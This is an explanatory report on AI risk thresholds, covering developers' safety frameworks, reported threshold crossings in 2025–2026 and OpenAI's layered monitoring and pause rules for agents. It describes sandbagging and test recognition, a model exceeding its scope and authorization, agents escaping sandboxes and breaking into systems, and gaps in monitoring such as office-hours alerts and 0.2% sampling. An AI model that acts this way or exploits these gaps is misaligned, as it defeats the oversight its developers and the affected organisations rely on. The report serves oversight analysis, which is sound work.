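For a sound program with p at 1%, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four errors are 8.1%, 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These add up to 89.2%, so the program leaves the green zone by chance 10.8% of the time.

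| True error rate | Green (0–4 errors) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.2% | 10.75% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A program with three times the tolerated error rate stays green 12.8% of the time, and a single threshold can't fix this. If the hospital acted only at seven errors, it would wrongly flag a sound program just 1.4% of the time but pass the program with a 3% error rate 37.5% of the time. The Committee rejected a single threshold for this reason.

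With three zones, the response can match the strength of the evidence. A green result requires no action. In yellow, the Committee required the bank to hold more capital unless it could show that its model was sound. In red, the increase was automatic except in extraordinary circumstances. For the head-scan program, a yellow result might require the department running it to audit another 250 readings within a week. A sound program would come out green in that second audit 89% of the time, and a 3% program only 13% of the time. A red result might suspend the program at once, since a sound program would get one only about once in 4,000 audits.

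Yellow shouldn't trigger anything drastic, because a sound program has a 37% chance of turning yellow at least once a year if the hospital audits a fresh sample every quarter. Larger samples help a great deal. With 1,000 readings, the Committee's method would start the yellow zone at 15 errors, and a program with a 3% error rate would stay green less than 0.1% of the time.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, and errors with a common cause aren't. If the program misreads images from a new scanner, ten wrong readings may reflect one problem. The Committee made a similar allowance for sound models that produce a burst of exceptions when markets change suddenly. For a hospital, ten errors with one cause still call for action, but the right action may be to stop using the program on that scanner's images and keep using it elsewhere.

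The current rules, in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, keep the same boundaries and call the middle zone amber. They also count a day as an exception if the bank can't produce the figures. AI audits should likewise count a missing record as an error, so that nobody gains by losing one.

### Leaving a margin below the danger point

A threshold needs to be below the point where a system becomes dangerous, with enough margin for test error and for the time people need to act. For example, if a model would be dangerous without stronger security once its true score on hacking tasks reached 60% (an invented figure), the threshold would need to be below 60%.

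1. The test has 100 tasks. A model with a true score of 60% will vary between sets of tasks with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. To catch it 95% of the time, the developer subtracts 1.64 times that, or 8 points.
2. The developer tests every two months, and scores are rising by 2 points a month. The model could gain 4 points before the next test.
3. Stronger security takes four months to build, which is another 8 points.
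4. The threshold should be 60 − 8 − 4 − 8 = 40%.

The growth rate is the least certain of these numbers. If scores rise by 4 points a month, the threshold drops to 28%. The margin in step 1 covers only random error. Testers who don't know how to get the best out of a model will underestimate its ability on every task, and adding tasks won't correct that.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief on thresholds does not give a method for calculating a margin from the time it takes to build safeguards. The same problem affects the named capability levels in developers' safety policies. If a level describes the dangerous ability itself, the developer needs an earlier trigger to start work on safeguards.

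Ordinary tools need margins too. If a hospital would withdraw a program that missed 10% of bleeds, and the committee that can withdraw it meets once a month, a review should start well before the miss rate reaches 10%.

### Combining measures and pooling related events

Some serious incidents are moderately bad in several ways but not extreme in any. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures and attacks at financial firms, accounts for these by combining measures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds. The table lists most of these thresholds, with the figures for countries and cost taken from Gomez and colleagues. Lost or compromised data is another measure.

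| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients, trading partners and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, or more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of trading partners; or more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value |
| Duration | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical service is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geographical spread | Two or more EU countries |
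| Cost | More than €100,000 |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely loss of important clients, or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements |

A payment failure that affects 4% of a small bank's clients for three hours and costs €120,000 would count as major because it crosses the thresholds for downtime and cost, even though it is far below the one for clients. A malicious break-in to systems behind critical functions counts as major whether or not it crosses these thresholds, much like the always-report events proposed for AI. A firm that can't count the affected clients has to estimate the number, so missing data doesn't exempt it from reporting.

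Requiring two measures to cross their thresholds also reduces false alarms. Suppose each of six measures had a 5% chance of crossing its threshold in a trivial incident, independently of the others. At least one would cross in about 26% of trivial incidents, but two or more would cross in only about 3%. The real gain would be smaller because the measures tend to rise together. For example, a longer outage can affect more clients.

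The client threshold has both a percentage and an absolute number because a percentage alone would be too lenient on large firms. An AI protocol should also set both, because 10% of users would be tens of millions of people for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

DORA also treats two or more small incidents as one major incident if they occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Most firms have to check for such patterns every month. California's SB 53 has no provision for adding incidents together, according to Gomez and colleagues.

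Gomez and colleagues illustrate what this misses with the sexualised images that people made with the chatbot Grok without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. On a severity scale of 1 to 5, one image might score 2 or 3. They score the whole pattern at 4 to 5 in one passage, but elsewhere they say that it reached 3 in several categories of harm and no higher in any. If the lower scores are right, pooling the images would not by itself trigger a threshold of 4. The protocol would also need a rule like DORA's for combining several moderate scores.

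Pooling depends on how broadly the cause is defined. Defining it as "the model made a mistake" would pool all of the system's errors, while tying it to one exact prompt would leave almost nothing to pool. A useful middle ground is to define the cause as something one repair would remove, such as a permission that several agents share.

### Tolerances for harms that never stop

Pooling doesn't help with standing conditions, because the total is always above the threshold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 560,000 of roughly 800 million weekly users. Gomez and colleagues apply the 0.07% to suicidal thoughts as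 well, but OpenAI gave a separate figure of 0.15% for users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

These figures count users in distress, whether or not ChatGPT has harmed them, and some people in any population that large will be in crisis. Financial regulation offers a way to set a threshold. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Bank of England requires firms to set *impact tolerances*, the point at which a disruption becomes intolerable. An AI developer could likewise state in advance what share of users in distress, or what rate of harmful replies to them, would require it to act.

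Gomez and colleagues propose that developers agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set triggers such as a spike above the baseline or a sustained rise. In its post, OpenAI provides only a snapshot and doesn't commit to any particular response if the 0.07% figure rises.

Measurement error is a serious obstacle. If the detector that finds these users had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 800,000 people, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for the whole group. Halving that rate would lower the measured share by 0.05 percentage points even if users' health did not change. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the numbers and that its estimates may change materially. A developer that replaces its detector should run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell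 whether a change in the measured share comes from the users or from the new detector.

A trigger based on change will never catch a slow rise if the developer recalculates the baseline every month. Gomez and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found that fewer than 1 in 1,000 had the potential to severely disempower the user, but that the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. To catch a drift like that, the developer has to compare each month's rate with the rate at a fixed date. The developer also needs an absolute ceiling, since a steady rate may have been too high from the beginning.

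The developer should probably set its tolerance on the system's replies, because it can change those directly. For example, OpenAI estimated that a model update caused a 65% drop in the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in difficult mental health conversations. The share of users in distress works as a key risk indicator, and the share of poor replies as a key control indicator. If more users are in distress, the developer should tolerate a smaller share of poor replies.

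### Who should set the threshold

Costs, margins and tolerances all involve judgements about how much harm is acceptable, so it matters who makes those judgements. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts in September and October 2024 to rate 98 statements about thresholds from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part.

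Respondents firmly rejected leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and were less opposed to leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). They were, on average, almost exactly neutral about governments and companies setting thresholds together without such a panel (−0.03). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54).

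Private-sector respondents were more reluctant about oversight. They averaged 0.5 on whether a company should notify an independent public body after crossing a capability threshold, against 1.33 for everyone else. They also tended to reject using the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models to scrutinize more closely (−0.17), which the others supported (0.79). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so these gaps are rough estimates.

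Respondents agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty (1.38) and that the limits of current model tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds seem desirable. The survey measures opinion among a selected group of experts, so it can't show which thresholds work.

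A company writing its own protocol would be sensible not to let the team that builds or sells a system choose its thresholds alone, and to make sure someone outside the team can check when the system crosses one. Respondents were neutral (0.00) on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because estimates of risk are so unreliable. As a compromise, the traffic-light test blocks a release automatically when the evidence is strong, but when the evidence is ambiguous, the developer has to show that the system is safe enough to release.

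## Tests before release and the thresholds that trigger review

Frontier developers already publish their own thresholds and decide for themselves when a model has crossed one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with frontier safety policies, including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each reported a model at or near one of their thresholds, so there is some record of how their policies work in practice.

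### From a test result to a release decision

These frameworks turn a test result into a decision in roughly six steps, which are easiest to follow in a single domain such as cybersecurity.

1. Choose the risk domain. Staff work out how a model could contribute to severe harm and pick the abilities to watch. OpenAI tracks three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.
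2. Test the model. Testers might ask it to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them.
3. Check the early-warning level. Google DeepMind sets an alert below the point it considers critical, so that staff have time to prepare safeguards. In 2025 its critical level for cyber was a model that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less.
4. Compare the model with the capability threshold. OpenAI has two, which it explains in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could open up new ones. In cyber, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a Critical model with suitable tools and access can discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them, with no need for step-by-step human direction.
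5. Apply the safeguards owed. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs them before deployment. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it.
6. Decide on release. By now the question is whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then advises the company's top leadership, which decides.

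A red flag needs both a threshold and a defined response. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, so a model can cross that threshold and still be released. Deciding whether the risks are low enough is the most important step, but also the vaguest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" and that OpenAI didn't specify how it would respond to a Critical model.

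Developers also disagree about what to compare the remaining risk with. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer can use a fixed past standard or count only the risk its model adds to what rival models already make possible. The second option allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". If developers' rules allow each new model to add 10% to the existing risk, and each model does, the risk after ten models is 2.6 times what it was, though no developer has broken its own rule.

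### The three frameworks in late 2026

The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A "misaligned" system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
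|---|---|---|---|
| Published version | Version 2, April 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Misuse (including cyberattacks and weapons), automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Levels | High, then Critical | A written description of each threshold, with few fixed tests | Tracked, then Critical, with early-warning tests |
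| What a threshold triggers | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical | The company's planned safeguards, with published reports on the remaining risk | Assessment and proportionate safeguards at Tracked, and the strictest review at Critical |
| Basis for release | Leaders judge whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | The company judges whether benefits justify the risk | An internal body approves a safety case |

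OpenAI's column is the least settled. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required one safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The earlier review matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

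Google DeepMind added its Tracked levels in April 2026. They apply once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter frontierrisk. The early-warning alert, by contrast, only signals that a model may soon reach the critical level. Google DeepMind requires an approved safety case before broad deployment, according to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

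Anthropic's most precise threshold concerns AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years of progress happen in one, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81.

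In November 2026, METR came close to reporting that the second condition had been met. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. This doesn't show that the threshold was crossed, because Anthropic's definition covers AI abilities as a whole. But the definition's baseline is the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI, and AI may already have been helping a year earlier, so the speedup over that baseline could be more than twofold. The estimate is at least a warning sign for that threshold.

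### Thresholds that developers have treated as reached

Developers have treated thresholds as reached for two reasons. A crossing is measured when the developer concludes from tests that the model has the ability the threshold describes, and precautionary when the developer can't rule that ability out and so acts as though the model has it.

| Date | Model | Level | Basis | What it set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
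| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | Google's early-warning alert for cyber | Measured | Faster work on safeguards and a response plan |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), mainly for biological and similar weapons | Precautionary | Stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI's High level in biology | Precautionary | Biological safeguards at launch |
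| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's High level in cyber | Precautionary | Cyber safeguards at launch |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level in cyber | Precautionary | A public notice and more tests |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's Critical level in cyber | Measured | Stronger safeguards for development and release |

Google's alert worked much as an early warning should. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's statement that the model "has passed our early warning alert threshold". The model was still below the critical level, but Google thought a revision in the next few months could reach it and sped up its work on safeguards.

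In the middle three rows, the developers were less sure that the model had crossed the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it said it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but had not determined whether it had. At the launch of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity on similar grounds.

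OpenAI acted before it was certain that Astra had reached the Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out that level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. After 25 days of gathering more evidence and running more tests, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. OpenAI's new monitoring, one of its safeguards, added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin.

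Four of the six entries are precautionary, so the trigger has usually been a developer's admission that it can't rule an ability out. This is sensible for severe risks, because developers apply safeguards before anyone has proved the danger. But the developer has to decide how much doubt is enough, and Anthropic has not always decided the same way. It applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of such doubt. In February 2026 it determined that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, though it acknowledged in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

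Anthropic still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Declaring that the model had crossed the threshold would therefore have made less difference, because some extra scrutiny followed anyway.

### Why tests can understate a risk

Testers may fail to draw out what a model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its past evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to reason in writing before it answers) and best-of-N (giving the model several attempts and keeping the best). Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, but repeated attempts can make a big difference. If a model has a 10% chance of writing a working attack on each independent attempt, an attacker who makes 20 attempts and can check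 which ones work has an 88% chance of getting at least one.

Testing a model alone can also miss what several copies could do together. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of agents did 4.3 times as well as single-agent systems on a test of cyber vulnerabilities. A developer that tests only one agent may underestimate what the model can do when customers run it in teams.

A more troubling possibility is that a model recognises the test. It could then hide a dangerous ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or hide a dangerous tendency by behaving better than it would in real use. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging as a subject for research. Anthropic's policy cites AI's growing ability "to detect and manipulate testing" as one reason the company can't guarantee it will always be able to show that its systems won't commit sabotage.

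A longer test won't expose a model that fails on purpose, so developers have to look for signs of deception in other ways, such as reading the model's written reasoning or examining its internal workings. OpenAI now tests how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. In its example, a monitor can more easily catch a model that writes down its intention to cheat than one that doesn't.

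Anthropic recommends especially high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind safety assessments, because those systems might have manipulated the evidence. For now, a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities is a good reason to add safeguards, but a low score is a weaker reason to leave them out. A model may be able to hide its ability to break into a well-protected system, but it can't easily fake that ability.

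### Holding models back without a capability crossing

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users. Some of the major decisions of late 2026, including this one, did not follow from a capability threshold.

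Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", where a model gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors. An agent that gives up at every obstacle is not much use, but one that always keeps going may use a password without permission. A developer that sets a release threshold for only one of these qualities may meet it by making the other worse, so it should measure both on the same tasks.

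The decision shows why a framework needs thresholds for behaviour as well as ability. OpenAI had already begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, after designating it Critical in cyber. Its newer model could have had the same level of ability and still been less safe to deploy, because it was less reliable at staying within its authority. OpenAI called its bar "extremely high", but outsiders can't check it without a published measure, such as the share of tasks in which the model exceeds its permissions.

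Anthropic's delay had even less to do with a particular test result. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Small-scale internal research continued.

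Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no specific incident or concern had prompted it. He said Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was insufficient by January. He argued that six weeks was substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, a six-week delay now also forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier. CNN reported, in a story carried by Scripps News, that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, but the same story says the company had kept releasing models in recent months, so the extent of any pause is unclear.

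Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait for new models that advance the state of the art. The wait starts when training ends, and until it is over Anthropic does not use the model in research to make its successors more capable. This is meant to give people time to study the model first. In the meantime, staff can use it for safety and security research if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally.

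This rule has an advantage over a capability threshold. The end of training triggers the wait, so a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can't exempt a model, though someone still has to judge whether the model advances the state of the art. Two weeks is short, however. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the company's own measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop the wait if it proved inconvenient.

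### The dispute over binding triggers

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional pledge on 24 February 2026. It now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to follow some of the stricter ones only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

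Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. It also says it can't specify far in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be sufficient.

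OpenAI made a similar allowance in 2025. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Critics respond that a pledge that lapses under competitive pressure offers little protection, because that pressure is the most likely reason for a company to want to ignore its threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on the company, but he sees flexibility as its basic design principle.

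The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that even a binding version of Anthropic's current approach would be too weak. Its *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risk very small probably requires many years of slower development. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, the group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. On this view, waiting for a model to cross a threshold uses up time that safety research needs.

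Some practical evidence supports the case against rigid triggers. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic counted it as a shortfall that staff finished a set of evaluations three days late, although they had used the time to test the models better. The old policy also required a safety buffer based on how quickly abilities grow as models get larger, which the company didn't know how to predict with confidence. Rules like these can make staff meet a deadline at the expense of a good test. These problems are reasons to write better deadlines and buffers, but they don't show that a company should be free to continue once it has found a serious danger.

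Another objection is that developers and governments exaggerate the danger. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, accepts the need for caution but thinks the warnings are "becoming a panic" and that AI companies should manage the risks themselves. Some opponents of a slowdown add that restrictions could let China overtake the United States. If these critics are right, an automatic pause would give up benefits for little gain in safety. The objection is stronger against a general pause than against a trigger for a specific ability, because people can doubt the warnings of extinction and still want safeguards on a model that can hack hospitals or banks.

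Both sides can cite events from late 2026. OpenAI withheld a model and Anthropic delayed one when no published capability threshold required it, so companies with discretion do sometimes hold back. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But each company set its own terms and could have gone ahead instead, and outsiders could not have predicted either decision from the published thresholds.

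The collective action problem is an argument for rules that bind every developer at once, and Anthropic and OpenAI both now say they want such rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the law should slow AI development, but he rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI proposes that leading developers adopt a shared series of thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, so that careful companies don't lose out commercially. To cross the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can monitor a system's behaviour well enough.

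Shared rules would reduce the commercial penalty for stopping, but they would not make dangerous abilities easier to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to track general progress, but acknowledges that no intelligence score can guarantee that people will be able to control a system. Amodei proposes no threshold values and would leave them to a qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

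## Monitoring systems in use and responding to alerts

Even good pre-release tests can't replace monitoring a system in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of "metagaming", in which a model tries to work out what a test is meant to measure. Models that often metagamed respected warnings more in production than in comparable test cases, which surprised the company. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models but less useful for predicting how often a given model would misbehave.

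The right kind of monitoring depends on the system. An agent can do serious damage in minutes, but operators can log its commands as it works. A prediction tool usually gets worse over weeks or months, and operators may need just as long to find out which of its predictions were wrong.

### From a flagged action to a paged human

An agent taking a coding test at OpenAI might request a file from a server outside its sandbox, the closed environment that should contain it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the checks such a request would now go through. The checks are layered; the first use few resources, and later ones are more thorough. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* gives the details of each layer.

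1. Layer 0 screens the activity. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity as it works. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms that result.
2. Layer 1 reads the conversation. A language model goes through the agent's recent messages, written reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate the test.
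3. Layer 2 investigates. Another agent reconstructs what happened, and can check the purpose of the test and run code in isolation. This matters for the file request, because some coding tests allow downloads. A security investigator looks for cases that may need someone to intervene, and a separate alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.
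4. Layer 3 compares the conversation with outside evidence. For sensitive work, including evaluations, it checks network logs, system records and past incidents. If the network log shows that the outside server sent the file, the agent really did get out.
5. The security investigator alerts a human. High-priority alerts typically reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert, if paging is switched on. Some critical alerts also pause the work automatically.

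Layer 0 also passes on a random 5% of the activity it did not flag. The probes may not detect new kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI is still evaluating whether they can. The sample gives the later layers a chance to find what the probes missed, and it can help estimate how much they missed.

The random sample can make up a much larger share of the later layers' work than its 5% rate suggests. Suppose the probes flagged 100,000 of a million runs. The sample would add 45,000 of the remaining 900,000, so nearly a third of the runs reaching Layer 1 would come from the sample.

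OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) and its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, skip Layer 0 and go straight to the Layer 1 reviewer. The reviewer checks this work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards also checking it at least every 30 minutes, which would help with turns that last for hours.

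### What the monitoring covers and who hears about it

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring since the July breach. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model uses tools. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work with models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI replayed the July records, the new system gave a warning more than 30 hours before the breach.

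However, wide coverage doesn't guarantee a quick response. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts to human responders work only during office hours, and they are off for internal Codex traffic. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

| Who | What they learn | When |
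|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security and training teams | An agent may have escaped its sandbox or entered a system without permission | Typically within 15 minutes of the initial alert, where paging is on |
| Responders for work outside frontier training | A monitor has flagged a case that needs a person | During office hours |
| Alignment reviewers | Serious failures and patterns that recur across cases | When they compare reports |
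| An outside user | The system has paused the conversation, with information to review | At the pause, where the product supports it |
| A business customer's security team | An automated alert | If the customer has set alerts up |

The last two rows concern people outside OpenAI, and OpenAI does not routinely send flagged external cases to its own reviewers. A company that uses Astra therefore needs its own protocol, with a named person to receive these alerts and a rule for what that person does next.

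Anthropic relies more on reviewing records afterwards. Diario TI reports that an automated system reads transcripts of internal use, and that for part of the traffic it reads only a random 0.2%. The cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations were in that part. With a 0.2% sample, about 350 bad runs have to occur before there is an even chance that the monitor has read one of them, compared with 14 for a 5% sample. Sampling at either rate can reveal a common problem but is not a good way to catch a single serious break-in.

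Closer monitoring uses more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though it varies widely between types of work. If the monitored work made up a quarter of the company's computing, monitoring would add about 5% to the company's total.

OpenAI lets training continue during most investigations, which avoids some delay. It also leaves the model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags something. If a flag lowered the reward, the model might learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI tracks the number of flags over the course of training and uses it in deciding whether to continue or modify a run.

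### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's 30-minute rule, announced in August, applies only to the most serious alerts, those for a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs that OpenAI introduced in November. Each job has an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once someone stops a job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request, which pauses all the jobs.

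Most of the delay in stopping an agent comes from noticing the problem and deciding how to respond. If the next check is up to 30 minutes away, paging staff takes 15 minutes and they use their full 30 minutes to decide, the agent could keep working for about 75 minutes after its first bad action.

The best argument for pausing by default is that alerts which staff can't clear are more likely to be real. With invented numbers:

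1. Of 100 top-priority alerts, 20 are real and 80 are false.
2. Within 30 minutes, staff correctly clear 70% of the false ones, which is 56. They never clear a real one by mistake.
3. That leaves 44 alerts, of which 20 are real. The chance that an alert is real has risen from 20% to 45%.

Suppose a pause costs $100,000 and a missed break-in costs $10 million. By the formula for weighing misses against false alarms, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real break-in exceeds about 1%. The staff should therefore pause at 45%, but they should also have paused at 20%, before investigating, unless a half-hour delay would add little harm.

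Waiting avoids 56 unnecessary pauses, which saves $5.6 million, but lets 20 real incidents run for another half hour. Waiting is worthwhile only if that half hour adds less than $280,000 of harm per incident on average. That seems optimistic for an agent that is already breaking into other companies' systems, so OpenAI has good reason to pause some work automatically.

The rule also deals with the mistake of 27 June. Knowing why agents are using an unapproved route doesn't make the flag false. But the rule applies only to alerts rated as likely violations of a critical boundary, so it would have helped only if the monitoring had rated the activity that way.

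Pausing by default also has drawbacks. Frequent pauses delay research, and tired staff may start dismissing uncertain alerts as false as the 30 minutes run out. Managers may also want to narrow the definition of a critical boundary so that the rule applies less often. To guard against these last two problems, the company could have someone outside the team reread a sample of cleared alerts and record every change to the definition.

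A pause can also be dangerous. Stopping a training run mostly wastes time, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors without them. For systems like that, the protocol should specify in advance how to reach a safe state, such as by letting the agent finish the current record and then restricting it to read-only access. If the concern is what an agent might reach, another option is to cut off its network access.

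### Routine signs for prediction tools

A hospital's patient-deterioration tool or a bank's credit model rarely produces an event dramatic enough to page someone about, so its owner has to watch for gradual changes in a few numbers.

| Sign | How to compute it | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sensitivity and positive predictive value | Once outcomes arrive |
| Calibration | The number of events that happened divided by the number the tool predicted | Once outcomes arrive |
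| Shift in inputs | This month's data compared with the data from when the tool worked well | The same day |
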